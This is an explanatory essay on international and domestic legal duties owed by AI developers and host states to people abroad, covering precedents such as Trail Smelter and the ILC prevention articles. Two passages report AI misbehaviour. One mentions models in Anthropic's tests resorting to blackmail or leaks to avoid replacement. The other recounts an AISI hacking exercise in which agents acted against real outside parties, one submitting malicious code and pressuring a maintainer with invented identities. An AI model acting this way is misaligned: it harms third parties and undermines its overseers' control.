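# Obligations of AI developers toward people outside their own country

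## Who might owe what to people abroad

Companies that train the most capable AI models may have legal or moral duties toward people in other countries whom their systems reach. The subject also includes governments, because the government of the country where a company works can restrain it in ways that foreigners cannot. Lawyers have argued for most of a century over older versions of the problem, involving factory smoke and nuclear reactors. Most of the people affected by AI systems live outside the few places where those systems are made.

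Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models from 2025, using a list that the research group Epoch AI curates by hand. Institutions in the United States had a part in 50 of them, Chinese institutions in 30 and South Korean ones in 5, while Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. Companies made 87 of the 95, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together accounted for 42.

The users are far more spread out. By late September 2026 OpenAI was citing 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, and Google and Meta each count more than a billion monthly users for Gemini and Meta AI. The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay* cites an estimate by the market research firm Sensor Tower that almost 90 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users were outside the United States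 and Canada around the start of 2026. If that share has held, about a billion people outside those two countries use ChatGPT every week. This number is approximate because it multiplies one firm's estimate by another firm's count, but other evidence also suggests that use is widespread abroad. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users mainly write in a language other than English and that relative growth has been fastest in Africa and Asia. In November an OpenAI executive said that India now has more weekly users than any other country, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). Microsoft found the highest rates of AI use at the end of 2025 in the United Arab Emirates, at 64.0 percent of working-age people, and Singapore, at 60.9 percent.

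In this section, a developer is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the Chinese firm Moonshot. A host state is a state where a developer builds or runs its models, today usually the United States or China. An affected state is one whose population is harmed or put at risk by the actions of a developer or host state. People abroad are those who are neither citizens nor residents of the host state, whether or not they have used an AI system.

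### Four ways to be affected

The most obvious case is a user abroad. Someone in Jakarta who asks a chatbot about a drug dose, perhaps in a language its engineers hardly tested, relies on choices those engineers made in California or Hangzhou. Users at least have some relationship with the developer through an account and terms of service, and they can stop using the product.

Other people's use of an AI model can harm someone who has never used it. A criminal in one country can use a model to write malware against a hospital in another. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article from the non-profit Partnership on AI about systems that act on their own through other software, lists such attacks and online disinformation among the harms that easily cross borders. The harm can also be unintentional. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered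 suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal.

When an intelligence agency uses a model to analyze intercepted messages, or an army uses one to pick targets, the people affected are often foreigners, whom domestic law commonly protects less than citizens. They have no contract with the developer, and most will never learn that a model was involved.

Tran also discusses catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks and AI-enabled military or nuclear systems that start or escalate a conflict, with consequences beyond what any single state could regulate or repair. Tran acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely such events are. In the essay *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025), a law professor in Singapore, notes that more than two billion people have no internet connection. These people are exposed to the same risks even though they get little direct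 benefit from chatbots, and they cannot opt out.

A developer can end its dealings with a country's users by closing its service there, but this does not protect people in that country from surveillance by a foreign army or from an engineered pandemic.

### Who might owe a duty, and what kind

The developer knows the most about an AI system and can change it. Some developers acknowledge in writing that outsiders' interests count. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes it as a public benefit corporation. It must therefore balance its stockholders' financial interests with "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct" and with its stated purpose of developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This wording isn't limited to people in the United States, but it gives a farmer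 in Kenya no grounds to sue. Under Delaware's corporation statute, the directors owe no duty to the affected people themselves, and only stockholders above a minimum holding can sue to enforce the balancing.

A host state can bind the developer by law, demand information from it and stop a release, but it also has reasons to hold back. Chesterman observes that governments outside the European Union have been wary of new AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. A government also answers to its own voters, who would bear the burden of protecting people abroad. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether it may therefore give less weight to people abroad, and one view is that states are trustees for humanity.

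An affected state has duties to its own population. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), a paper on how legal rights for AI systems could fit with safety, argues that a state may in some cases breach international law if it fails to protect civilians from killing by non-state actors, possibly including AI. An affected state can block a service or regulate the local firms that deploy it, but it cannot inspect a training run in another country. Many affected states also take no part in intergovernmental discussions of the rules. Chesterman reports that a UN advisory body found that the rich countries of the G7 were party to all the prominent AI governance efforts it examined, while more than a hundred other states were party to none.

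The most familiar duty any of these parties might owe is not to harm. A developer should not release a system that it knows will injure people abroad, and a host state should not allow the release. A duty to warn and consult might require a host state that learns of a dangerous capability to tell the governments whose power grids are vulnerable to it, and to hear them out before deciding what to do.

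A duty to repair means paying for harm or undoing it, and how to do so depends largely on the kind of harm. Tran uses the political scientist Louis Pauly's classification of risks by how complex they are and how quickly someone must respond. Private insurance can work where the victim is identifiable and the loss countable, and major insurers are already piloting policies for losses from chatbot errors. After a nuclear accident, the state often has to cover losses above the limit of private insurance. Fast and complex shocks, such as a financial crisis, have needed coordinated public rescues, while slow and diffuse environmental damage has exceeded what insurance markets can cover. AI could cause harm of all these types. Tran considers vaccine injury schemes and nuclear liability conventions as models for a cross-border fund, but asks why taxpayers should underwrite a private company's risk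 if its product is not a public good in the way that vaccination is. Given the rivalry between the leading states, Tran does not propose a particular institution.

A duty to share protection is the most demanding, because it requires help as well as restraint. It might mean giving foreign hospitals early access to security fixes, or building safeguards that work as well in Burmese as in English. It can also conflict with caution, since a developer that withholds a model from a country to be safe may leave the people there worse off. Chesterman writes that many people in developing countries worry less about misuse of AI than about "missed uses" and being left behind.

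### Where legal duties come from

The duties described so far could be purely moral. A duty under international law needs a recognised source, and there are two main ones.

Treaties bind the states that join them. Two of the broadest are the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Both require states to refrain from violating rights and to protect people from violations by others. Of the two main host states, the United States has ratified only the first covenant and China only the second. There is also a long-running dispute about when a state's human rights duties extend to people outside its territory. Just Security holds that states must prevent human rights harms from AI agents within their borders and "arguably" beyond them.

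Customary international law is unwritten and arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. A customary rule binds even states that never signed anything, apart from the rare state that objected persistently while the rule was forming. The no-harm rule, which requires states to take care that activities on their territory do not cause significant harm in other states, is customary. It matters here because no worldwide treaty regulates the building of dangerous AI.

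An advisory opinion is a court's answer to a legal question outside any lawsuit. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court in The Hague, gives such opinions when the General Assembly or another authorised body asks. The opinion is not binding, but if the judges find that a customary rule exists, that rule is, and a government that ignores the opinion will have trouble explaining why the judges were wrong.

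Non-binding standards are the most common kind. Those for AI include UNESCO's recommendation on ethics, the OECD's AI principles and the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights apply to companies in general and call on them to find and prevent their harmful effects on people's rights. Nobody can sue a company merely for falling short of these standards, but they can influence binding law. A legislature can copy a standard into a statute, and a judge deciding what a careful company would have done may consider what companies have promised to do.

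Little of this binds companies directly, mostly because states make international law for one another. Companies do not join treaties and their practices do not count as custom, so international law leaves each state to control the firms on its territory. An affected state with a complaint about a model must therefore usually take it up with the host state. Some international law does reach beyond states. Individuals can go to prison for war crimes, though the International Criminal Court cannot try corporations. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* notes that human rights law increasingly governs relations between private parties, but calls this application controversial. Leaving control to states makes sense where governments hold the dangerous technology, but companies made more than nine in ten of last year's notable AI models. Chesterman compares the power of today's technology giants to that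 of the East India Company, which had its own army.

### A state's own act and a state's failure to act

It can bring that complaint in two forms. It may claim that the host state did the harm, which requires attribution, the legal test for treating an act as the state's own. Under articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001, an act belongs to a state chiefly when the one performing it is a state organ, a body exercising public authority under the state's law, or a private party acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Bombing by an army that uses a model is therefore an act of the state, but a company's release of a chatbot is not, even if the company is American, pays American taxes and sells to the American government.

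The affected state may instead argue that the host state should have tried to stop the company but did not. On this argument, the company's act remains private, and the host state is responsible only for its own lack of care. The standard is due diligence, which requires a proper effort but not success. A host state that made sensible rules, inspected and acted on warnings has met the standard even if disaster follows, while one that ignored the risk may have breached it. An article in Just Security applies this duty to AI agents and extends its protection to companies and individuals in other jurisdictions as well as their governments. The article says that international law "arguably" imposes such a duty. That caution is fair because it cites no case in which a court has applied the duty to AI.

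The article also raises the difficulty that states usually answer for foreseeable harms, while AI agents may do things that nobody foresaw. This objection seems weaker than it looks, because a host state may have plenty of notice of a kind of act even if it can't predict the particular one. Just Security mentions Anthropic's report that several models resorted to blackmail or leaks in its tests to avoid replacement. Once a developer has published a finding like that, its government can hardly claim that similar behavior by an agent was unforeseeable.

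Enforcement is the harder problem. An injured state can go to an international court, take countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps, such as sanctions) or turn to the UN Security Council. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute between states only if both consent. Neither the United States nor China has given general consent, and both can veto Security Council resolutions. That leaves a small injured state with countermeasures against a much larger economy.

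### What a negligence claim adds

A person abroad may do better to sue the developer for negligence under domestic law than to rely on international law. In common-law countries, she must show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused her a loss the law compensates. She can sue the company directly without a government taking up her claim, and the court can award money and order the company to hand over documents.

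Crossing a border makes each step harder. The court must decide whether it has jurisdiction over a foreign company and which country's law applies, often that of the place where the damage occurred. The Australian mayor's defamation complaint raised both problems and never went ahead. Supply chains also make it harder to establish who is liable. Tran imagines a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from the American company Meta. If the chatbot gives out false health information, the local firm is the clearer one to sue, and whether Meta owes the patient anything remains unsettled. Fault is also hard to prove when a system's maker discloses little about it. Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code. The European Union has revised its product liability rules with these disadvantages in mind, but it dropped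 a separate proposal on AI liability, and its rules will be of little use to a claimant in Manila. Tran expects cross-border harms to grow more frequent and more severe, which is plausible, though the argument is based more on the structure of the industry and a few examples than on decided cases.

Negligence law also works poorly for some of the people most exposed. It compensates those who can show a loss, so it suits users and people harmed by users. Someone secretly watched by a foreign agency will struggle to show any loss, and the agency may have immunity. People generally cannot sue over a risk that has not yet caused a loss.

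A developer can have a moral duty to people abroad even where it has no legal one, because moral duties do not need a treaty, a consenting state or a court with jurisdiction. If a developer knows that its model will help someone poison a city, it does wrong by releasing it, wherever the city is and whatever local law allows. Sceptics reply that a duty nobody can enforce has little effect when it costs money to honour. That is sometimes true, but moral claims also influence employees, customers and legislators, and much law began that way. In disputes over technology that crosses borders, the legal and moral answers can differ. Farmers whose fields a foreign smelter has damaged may have a legal claim that their government can press. A contract that forbids a government to use a model against its own citizens, but not against anyone else, may break no law even if it is morally wrong.

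## The Trail smelter and the duty not to harm other countries

The no-harm rule goes back to a dispute over smelter smoke. Between the world wars, the Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company smelted lead and zinc at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. Sulphur dioxide from the smelter drifted down the Columbia River gorge into Washington State, where farmers blamed it for damage to crops and trees.

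The farmers had no good way to sue. Courts in British Columbia did not normally hear claims about damage to land in another country, and a court in Washington State had little power over a Canadian company. Their government took up the matter instead. In a convention signed at Ottawa in 1935, Canada agreed to pay the United States $350,000 for all damage before 1932 (reprinted with the later rulings in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case*, 1941). The two governments left the remaining questions to three arbitrators: an American, a Canadian and a Belgian chairman.

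The arbitrators toured the valley and the smelter in July 1937 and heard evidence in Spokane, Washington and Ottawa. In April 1938 they awarded $78,000 for further damage from the fumes between 1932 and 1937, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law. That brought Canada's bill to $428,000. The arbitrators thought the data too poor to decide how the smelter should run, so two scientists spent until October 1940 studying how the gas moved. They used balloons, aeroplanes and recording instruments on both sides of the border, at Canada's expense.

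In its second award, in March 1941, the tribunal denied the United States another $34,807 for damage since October 1937 and $38,657.79 for the cost of its own investigations. It found no proof of new injury and knew of no case in which a government had recovered what it spent on preparing a national claim. A state harmed by AI might face the same problem, since finding out which model did what, and on whose instructions, could cost more than the damage.

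The case is famous for a passage in the second award, where the arbitrators wrote that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" in such a way that fumes injure another state's territory, or the people and property there. The rule applies only if the case is "of serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. The arbitrators held Canada "responsible in international law for the conduct of the Trail Smelter", although a private company ran it, and imposed lasting controls on the smelter's emissions.

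The Trail smelter case is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. The arbitrators found no earlier international case on air pollution, so they drew on US Supreme Court disputes between American states, above all Georgia's suit against two copper smelters in Tennessee. Canada did not contest the general principle and had already accepted responsibility for the damage in the convention. The arbitrators did not base their decision on how carefully Canada had supervised the company, which is the main issue in a modern claim. The case matters mostly because later courts and lawyers kept citing it.

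### From smoke to a general duty

The International Court of Justice stated a broader version of this duty in its first contested case, Corfu Channel. In 1946, British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the Court held in 1949 that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships, because a state must not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate the rights of other states. Corfu Channel may be a more useful precedent for AI than Trail Smelter because it is not about pollution and concerns a government that failed to warn of a danger it was not shown to have created.

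Pulp Mills, which the Court decided in 2010, shows that a state can break the law by skipping required procedures, even if the feared damage never occurs. Uruguay had authorised pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina. The Court found that Uruguay should have notified Argentina and negotiated first, but that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution. Argentina won a declaration but no money. The Court also held that before a state starts an industrial project that could seriously harm a shared resource across a border, it must assess the project's environmental effects.

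Meanwhile the International Law Commission had been trying to write the duties down since 1978, as Pemmaraju (2023) recounts in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. The law on state wrongdoing left a gap, because a lawful activity that everyone conducts with care can still injure people abroad. The Commission could not agree on who should pay in such cases, and in 1992 it separated prevention from compensation. It finished 19 articles on prevention in 2001, with Pemmaraju in charge, and added a set of principles on allocating loss in 2006. Under those principles a state should ensure that victims receive prompt and adequate compensation, chiefly by making the operator liable without proof of fault and requiring it to carry insurance.

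Neither text is a treaty, though treaties on oil spills and nuclear accidents follow a similar pattern. The UN General Assembly took note of both texts, which creates no legal obligations. The United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) listed no treaty based on the articles, and in 2025 the Court still called them drafts.

In July 2025, the International Court of Justice issued an advisory opinion on climate change that all fifteen judges supported, according to Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark advisory opinion on states' legal obligations*. In the text that the United Nations circulated to the General Assembly, the judges wrote that the duty to prevent harm also applies to global environmental concerns, and that a risk of significant harm can come from the combined acts of many states and private companies. The Court rejected some governments'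 argument that the duty covers only direct damage across a border, as from a smelter to a farm, and so could not apply to emissions from around the world that mix in the air.

The Court also addressed a state's responsibility for emissions by private companies, which the Trail arbitrators had left vague. Governments had argued that these emissions are not the act of any state. The judges answered that this did not matter, because a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate the companies. Applied to model releases, this reasoning is the best available argument that the United States or China owes people abroad some supervision of its AI developers. But it is an argument by analogy, since the Court was interpreting a duty to protect the environment alongside a large body of climate treaties, and AI has nothing comparable.

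### What a careful host state does

The 2001 articles are still the clearest account of what prevention involves in practice. They begin with risk, which the International Law Commission (2001) defined to include both a high chance of significant harm abroad and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". A government therefore cannot dismiss a danger merely because it is unlikely if the harm would be disastrous. The Commission's commentary singled out "ultra-hazardous" activities, which rarely cause harm but cause grave harm when they do. The Commission left out activities with a very low chance of causing harm that is significant but not disastrous, because otherwise almost every activity would count.

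Once there is such a risk, the duties follow roughly in this order:

1. Assess. The host state must see to it that someone examines the possible harm abroad before it decides anything. The company may do the work, but the government accepts responsibility for the conclusions.
2. Authorise. Nobody may start the activity, or make a major change to it, without the state's permission. This applies to activities already under way as well, and the state can withdraw permission from an operator that breaks the terms.
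3. Notify. If the assessment points to a risk of significant harm, the host state must tell the states likely to suffer it, hand over the technical information, and hold its decision for up to six months while they reply.
4. Consult. Any of the states concerned can ask for talks, and they must look for a fair balance between the value of the activity and the danger. The affected state has no veto. If talks fail the host state may go ahead, but it must still take the other's interests into account.
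5. Monitor. The host state must inspect and enforce, and both sides must exchange information for as long as the activity lasts.
6. Warn. In an emergency the host state must notify the affected state without delay, by the fastest means it has.

The Centre for International Law's text of the *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) also lets a host state withhold information vital to its national security or to industrial secrets, provided it cooperates in good faith and shares as much as it can. This exception would matter a great deal for AI, because most of what an affected state would want to know about a dangerous model, such as how to elicit its worst behaviour, falls into one of these categories. The six-month pause also fits AI poorly, because many developers now release models more often than that.

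Some of these duties bind only states that have accepted them by treaty. The Court's climate opinion confirms that customary law requires states to regulate dangerous activities, enforce their rules and assess the risks. It requires notice and consultation only when they are necessary to work out the right precautions, and the judges did not adopt the six-month pause. The duty to warn has firmer support in Corfu Channel, because the Court based it on "elementary considerations of humanity".

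The Alabama arbitration of 1872 addressed how much care a state must take to prevent harm to other countries. It concerned a Confederate warship that Britain had let its shipyards build during the American Civil War. Britain argued that a government need only take the care it ordinarily takes at home, while the United States wanted diligence in proportion to the danger. The arbitrators leaned towards the American view, and said that a government whose laws are too weak to restrain its people must amend them. That precedent is awkward for a host state that explains its inaction on AI by saying it has no AI statute.

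The Trail award itself contains a competing idea, in its account of a quarrel between two Swiss cantons over a shooting range near their boundary. The Swiss court let the shooting continue after improvements, holding that the neighbouring canton could not demand absolute safety, or more precautions than were usual for ranges in the interior. On that view, a government that exposes its own citizens and foreigners to the same AI risk has treated the foreigners fairly. But people who live near a range inside the canton, unlike those across the boundary, can vote for the people who regulate it, so the Commission's approach seems better. It expects the care of "a good Government", with more care when the hazard is greater, and it expects more from rich states with strong institutions than from poor ones. The Court quoted that last point with approval in 2025. Both main host states have the means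 to inspect a developer.

### Whether the rule reaches AI

The first obstacle to applying the 2001 articles to AI is that their opening line covers only activities that risk harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission explained that it wanted to exclude the foreign effects of monetary or social policy, and that the harm must follow from a physical quality of the activity, "in response to a natural law". A false story about an Australian mayor is plainly outside this, and so is most disinformation and surveillance. Malware that shuts down a hospital's ventilators is harder to place. A strict reader would say that a model is text and arithmetic and emits nothing physical. Others would reply that software acts on machines, and that patients die as a result.

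The Commission's commentary gives the second group a little support. A footnote on treaties that imply a duty to assess foreign effects lists a 1927 agreement on interference between radio stations and a 1936 agreement on broadcasts that incite people in another country. The Commission evidently did not think of cross-border harm only as air and water pollution. But the footnote is about a different question, so it is too weak to build a case on.

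A claimant can avoid this obstacle by relying on customary international law, because the articles expressly leave other rules untouched and nothing in Corfu Channel requires a physical chain of cause and effect. But the duties to assess, notify and consult are most detailed in the articles and in environmental cases, so a lawyer who relies on the general principle alone will have to persuade a court that it includes those detailed duties.

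The threshold of harm is less of a problem. The Commission took "significant" to mean more than detectable but less than serious or substantial, and required the harm to be objectively measurable, such as damage to health, industry or property. The Trail arbitrators' standard, "serious consequence", was stricter. A cyberattack that closes a port would easily meet the Commission's threshold. The case of a chatbot that gives slightly bad medical advice to a great many people is less clear. No single error would be significant, but the Court has now accepted for the climate that small contributions can add up to a significant harm.

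States do not have to answer for harm that nobody could have foreseen. In the 1980s the Commission's members argued over how much a government has to know before it can be held accountable. A gas leak from a plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide had recently killed thousands of people in Bhopal, and Pemmaraju writes that developing countries feared having to answer for dangers that a multinational understood and they did not. One draft would have held a state accountable only if it knew of the activity or had the means of knowing. Those countries were no happier with a later version, which presumed that the state knew unless the evidence showed otherwise.

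The 2001 text avoids the presumption. The Commission's commentary uses an objective test: an activity carries a risk if a properly informed observer would have seen it, even if the people in charge did not. A state must also keep looking for such activities, and an activity considered safe when it began can later count as risky in law if scientists find a flaw. The test suits AI rather well, because a government cannot escape its duty by failing to ask what a model can do, and even in the richest countries officials now rely on developers to tell them.

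Smoke drifts across a border on its own, but many of the harms people fear from AI happen only if a user decides to cause them. The Commission considered a similar distinction in the case of a state that stockpiles weapons. It counted an accidental explosion as a risk of the activity, but not the possibility that the government will later fire the weapons in a war, because that takes a further policy decision. An AI agent that does damage by accident resembles the explosion, while a criminal who uses a model to attack a foreign bank at first seems closer to the war.

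But the comparison has limits, because a thief does not make policy and states have long been held responsible for failing to restrain private wrongdoers. The Trail arbitrators quoted the scholar Clyde Eagleton, who wrote that a state must protect others "against injurious acts by individuals from within its jurisdiction". This duty is harder to apply when the wrongdoer is in another country. Suppose a developer in California releases a model, and a criminal in Brazil uses it to harm a hospital in Spain. The criminal is within Brazil's jurisdiction, and only the developer is within that of the United States.

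The Court's climate opinion partly helps Spain. The judges held that a state can breach its duty even if no damage follows, and that other contributing causes do not excuse it. But to get compensation, Spain would have to show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the American failure to regulate and Spain's loss. That would be very hard if the criminal could have done the same thing with another country's freely downloadable model.

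### The dispute over cyberspace

Governments have already debated much of this in relation to hacking. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts against others by computer. The wording is close to that of the Corfu Channel judgment, but the experts listed it among voluntary norms of responsible behaviour.

France and the Netherlands both said in 2019 that due diligence legally binds states in cyberspace, and Finland, Germany and Japan have since agreed. Israel and New Zealand said in 2020 that they were not persuaded. Britain argued in 2021 that governments would hardly have called due diligence a non-binding norm if they believed it was already law, and that there was too little state practice to establish a specific customary rule for cyberspace. The United States has not endorsed a binding duty.

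The sceptics have a point about the word "should", since custom requires states to act from a sense of legal obligation. Their opponents reply that the duty attaches to territory and does not need new state practice for each new technology. The law on trespass in the air, for example, applies to drones without a special custom about them. The climate opinion strengthens this reply, because the Court extended an old general duty to a problem that the Trail arbitrators did not foresee. But it does not settle the matter, because the Court could cite decades of environmental declarations and treaties, while in cyberspace the states that would have the most to supervise are among the least willing to say that the duty exists.

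If the sceptics are right, an affected state could still complain of an attack by another government. It would have much weaker grounds to complain about an attack by a private person or a private company's AI agent that the other government merely failed to prevent.

### A government test that reached real people

An incident in July 2026 shows how the rule might apply to AI, and its limits. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times across several models, with open internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. AISI counted 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations outside the exercise, spread over ten of the runs. Claude Mythos 5, made by the American developer Anthropic, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol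 took the other two. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The first question is whether the test counts as Britain's conduct, because a state body ran it. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, identifies AISI as part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That makes it an organ of the British state, so its conduct is attributed to Britain. Britain might object that nobody at AISI told the agent to attack anyone. But under the Commission's separate articles on state responsibility, an organ's act belongs to the state even when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. The drafters had soldiers and officials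 in mind, and no court has decided whether the rule covers software. That may not matter, because public servants at AISI chose the task, opened the connection and turned off the filters.

AISI has not said where the maintainer lives, so there may have been no cross-border element. This example assumes that the project and its maintainer are in the Netherlands.

Britain's position on assessment looks weak. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also says it did not anticipate behaviour of this extent and severity. But the Commission's test is what a properly informed observer ought to have foreseen, and a Dutch lawyer would quote Anthropic's earlier report of blackmail by models in its tests. Britain could not make that excuse for later tests, because AISI has itself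 reported on the incident and followed up in October by examining why Mythos 5 attempted the attack.

Authorisation means little where the government is both operator and regulator, unless another office must approve the test. Notice and consultation fit badly because the agent picked its target during the test, so nobody could have known beforehand that the Netherlands was the state to notify. The Commission foresaw a similar problem. A host state that cannot identify every affected state in advance must notify the others as soon as it learns who they are, and has a reasonable time to find out. For AI agents, this may often be the only form of notice available, short of notifying every country before each test.

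Britain is most exposed on monitoring. The actions ran from 25 to 28 July, and AISI had no system watching the exercise as it happened. Its security team noticed only because general monitoring picked up unusual traffic. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It then told GitHub, the American-owned site that hosted the project, worked with it to inform the users whom the agents had contacted, and contacted other affected parties. It published a report within about ten days. This was a respectable effort to warn people, but the report mentions no notice to a foreign government, which the duty to warn would require in the example.

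The Netherlands could not claim compensation, because there was no damage. A claim that Britain failed to prevent a risk is more promising, because malicious code in shared software can spread to everyone who installs it, and AISI itself says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. Britain would answer that such code has no physical consequences and that the due diligence duty does not bind states in cyberspace. The second answer is weaker than usual here, because the duty Britain disputes concerns what a state permits others to do, and Britain ran this test itself.

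Britain could also argue that it had broken no rule of international law. It does not accept that a cyber operation is unlawful merely because it intrudes on another state's sovereignty, and an accident is hard to describe as deliberate interference in Dutch affairs. A court that agreed could rule for Britain even if it found the test careless and attributed it to Britain.

The United States, Anthropic's host state, is further from the events. Anthropic supplied the model, but a British agency ran it in Britain with the safeguards off. Anyone bringing a claim against the United States would have to argue that it should have stopped Anthropic from letting a foreign government test the model this way. That seems far-fetched, particularly because a careful host state should want outside testing.

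### Who could bring a case

The Dutch maintainer could not go to the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes only between states. In the Trail case too, the arbitrators said they were not deciding the claims of individuals, and the first $350,000 went to the US Treasury. The 2001 articles would at least prevent a host state from closing its courts to victims because of their nationality or because the injury happened abroad, but victims would still need a law in the host state to sue under.

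The Netherlands could sue Britain because both have accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, although Britain attaches reservations and requires six months' written notice of a claim. If the same test had taken place in an American government laboratory, the Netherlands would need American consent. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in 1985, during Nicaragua's case over American support for armed rebels. A state can still sue it under a treaty that gives the Court jurisdiction, but no such treaty covers the harms of AI in general. Otherwise, the United States would have to agree to a particular case after the harm is done. Canada did that in 1935, when the claimant was a friendly neighbour and both sides could measure the loss, but an American government defending its leading AI companies would have less reason to agree.

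The Court held in 2025 that states owe it to one another to protect the climate, because they all share the atmosphere and the high seas. Any state, even one that has suffered no injury, can therefore demand that a violator stop, though only injured states can claim reparation for themselves. The same reasoning might cover an AI system that endangered the whole world, but it would not cover an attack on one country's hospitals. Even where it applied, the Court would still need the consent of the states involved to hear a case.

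The Court can give an advisory opinion without the consent of the states concerned. The General Assembly can request one by a vote, in which no state has a veto, and it could ask what states owe each other when developers on their territory build dangerous AI. The Court would probably answer in general terms, as it did in its climate opinion, which left to later cases whether any particular state had broken the law. The answer would also be slow. The Assembly requested the climate opinion in March 2023 and the Court delivered it in July 2025. After a similar delay, an AI model at issue in the request would be several generations old. But an opinion could settle whether due diligence applies to software at all, a question sceptical governments have so far been able to leave open. Vanuatu, a Pacific state of roughly 300,000 people, led the campaign for the climate request, so countries with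 no AI developers of their own would not have to wait for a powerful state to ask.

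## The proposal that states are trustees of humanity

The Israeli legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti argues that a state holds its powers in trust for everyone its decisions affect, including foreigners, and has obligations to them even where no treaty requires it. These obligations would apply while a government is still making a decision. When a host state decides what to do about a powerful AI model, ordinary people abroad have no say, and the no-harm rule gives them little protection until a serious risk appears.

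In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2013) argues that sovereignty used to resemble owning a large estate separated from others by rivers or deserts, but now resembles owning a small apartment in a crowded high-rise with two hundred families, none of whom can move out.

Benvenisti rejects the view that a state is a public body at home, which must justify itself to its citizens, but a private owner abroad, free to do as it likes within its treaties. He calls this view "Janus-faced" in the abstract of an earlier draft, which appears in International Law Reporter's *Benvenisti* (2011). He thinks it made sense when peoples lived far apart and a law affected hardly anyone except those who had a hand in making it. He assigns the duties to states, rather than proposing that they hand their powers to global institutions, because states still make most of the important decisions.

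### Why a state would owe foreigners anything

Benvenisti offers several grounds, each of which he thinks leads to the same conclusion. One is self-determination. People govern themselves so that they can be what the philosopher Joseph Raz called part authors of their own lives. If officials in another country now decide much of what happens to them, electing their own parliament gives them less control than it used to. Benvenisti also cites the American constitutional idea that courts should look harder at laws that burden groups too weak to defend themselves in elections. Foreigners are an extreme example because they have no vote.

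The proposal also rests on the equal moral worth of all individuals. A government need not treat everyone alike, but if it treats foreigners worse than citizens, it must be able to explain why.

The remaining ground is that the earth originally belonged to everyone, so a state that keeps part of it for its own people owes everyone else an explanation. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, borrowed Cicero's comparison of the earth to a theatre, where a spectator has a right to a seat during the show but does not own it.

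The argument about territory has little to do with AI, since a model isn't a part of the earth that one nation took from what everyone held in common. The argument about self-determination applies much better. If an American agency allows a model onto the market, the model may affect hospitals in Manila as soon as hospitals in Ohio, but only patients in Ohio can vote against the people responsible.

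Philosophers disagree about who counts as affected by a decision. Robert Goodin would include anyone it might possibly affect, which for an advanced AI model means nearly everyone alive. Nancy Fraser would include only people subject to a structure of governance that sets the ground rules for their dealings with one another. Someone in Nairobi may fall outside her definition even if an American model harms him, because American law doesn't govern him. Klabbers (2013), in *AJIL Symposium*, an online debate about the article among international lawyers, complained that Benvenisti leaves the question open. But Benvenisti asks for much less than a vote for everyone affected, so a broad definition is less of a problem for his proposal, because a government can read a submission from anyone.

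### What the duties require

Benvenisti, in *AJIL Symposium*, sets out what he regards as a state's minimum duties to foreigners. A state must take their interests into account when it makes and carries out policy, and give the people it affects a voice in the process. It must accommodate their interests if it loses nothing by doing so, and in a catastrophe it may have to accept some loss. It must also account for its decisions, in practice by giving foreigners its reasons. These duties bind legislatures and courts as well as governments. They apply even if other states do not reciprocate, although a state may take that into account when it decides.

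Benvenisti says that parts of international law already work this way, such as the right of ships to pass through another state's straits. He cites a 1998 case in which the appeal judges of the World Trade Organization faulted how the United States had banned shrimp from countries whose boats endangered sea turtles. American officials had given the exporting countries no formal chance to be heard. The judges were applying a trade treaty, though, and Benvenisti wants the duty to hold without one. Klabbers pointed to evidence on the other side, including the Pulp Mills judgment, which Benvenisti had not discussed. In that case, the International Court of Justice found that the instruments Argentina relied on created no duty to consult the people living near the river. Benvenisti conceded that he had more empirical work to do.

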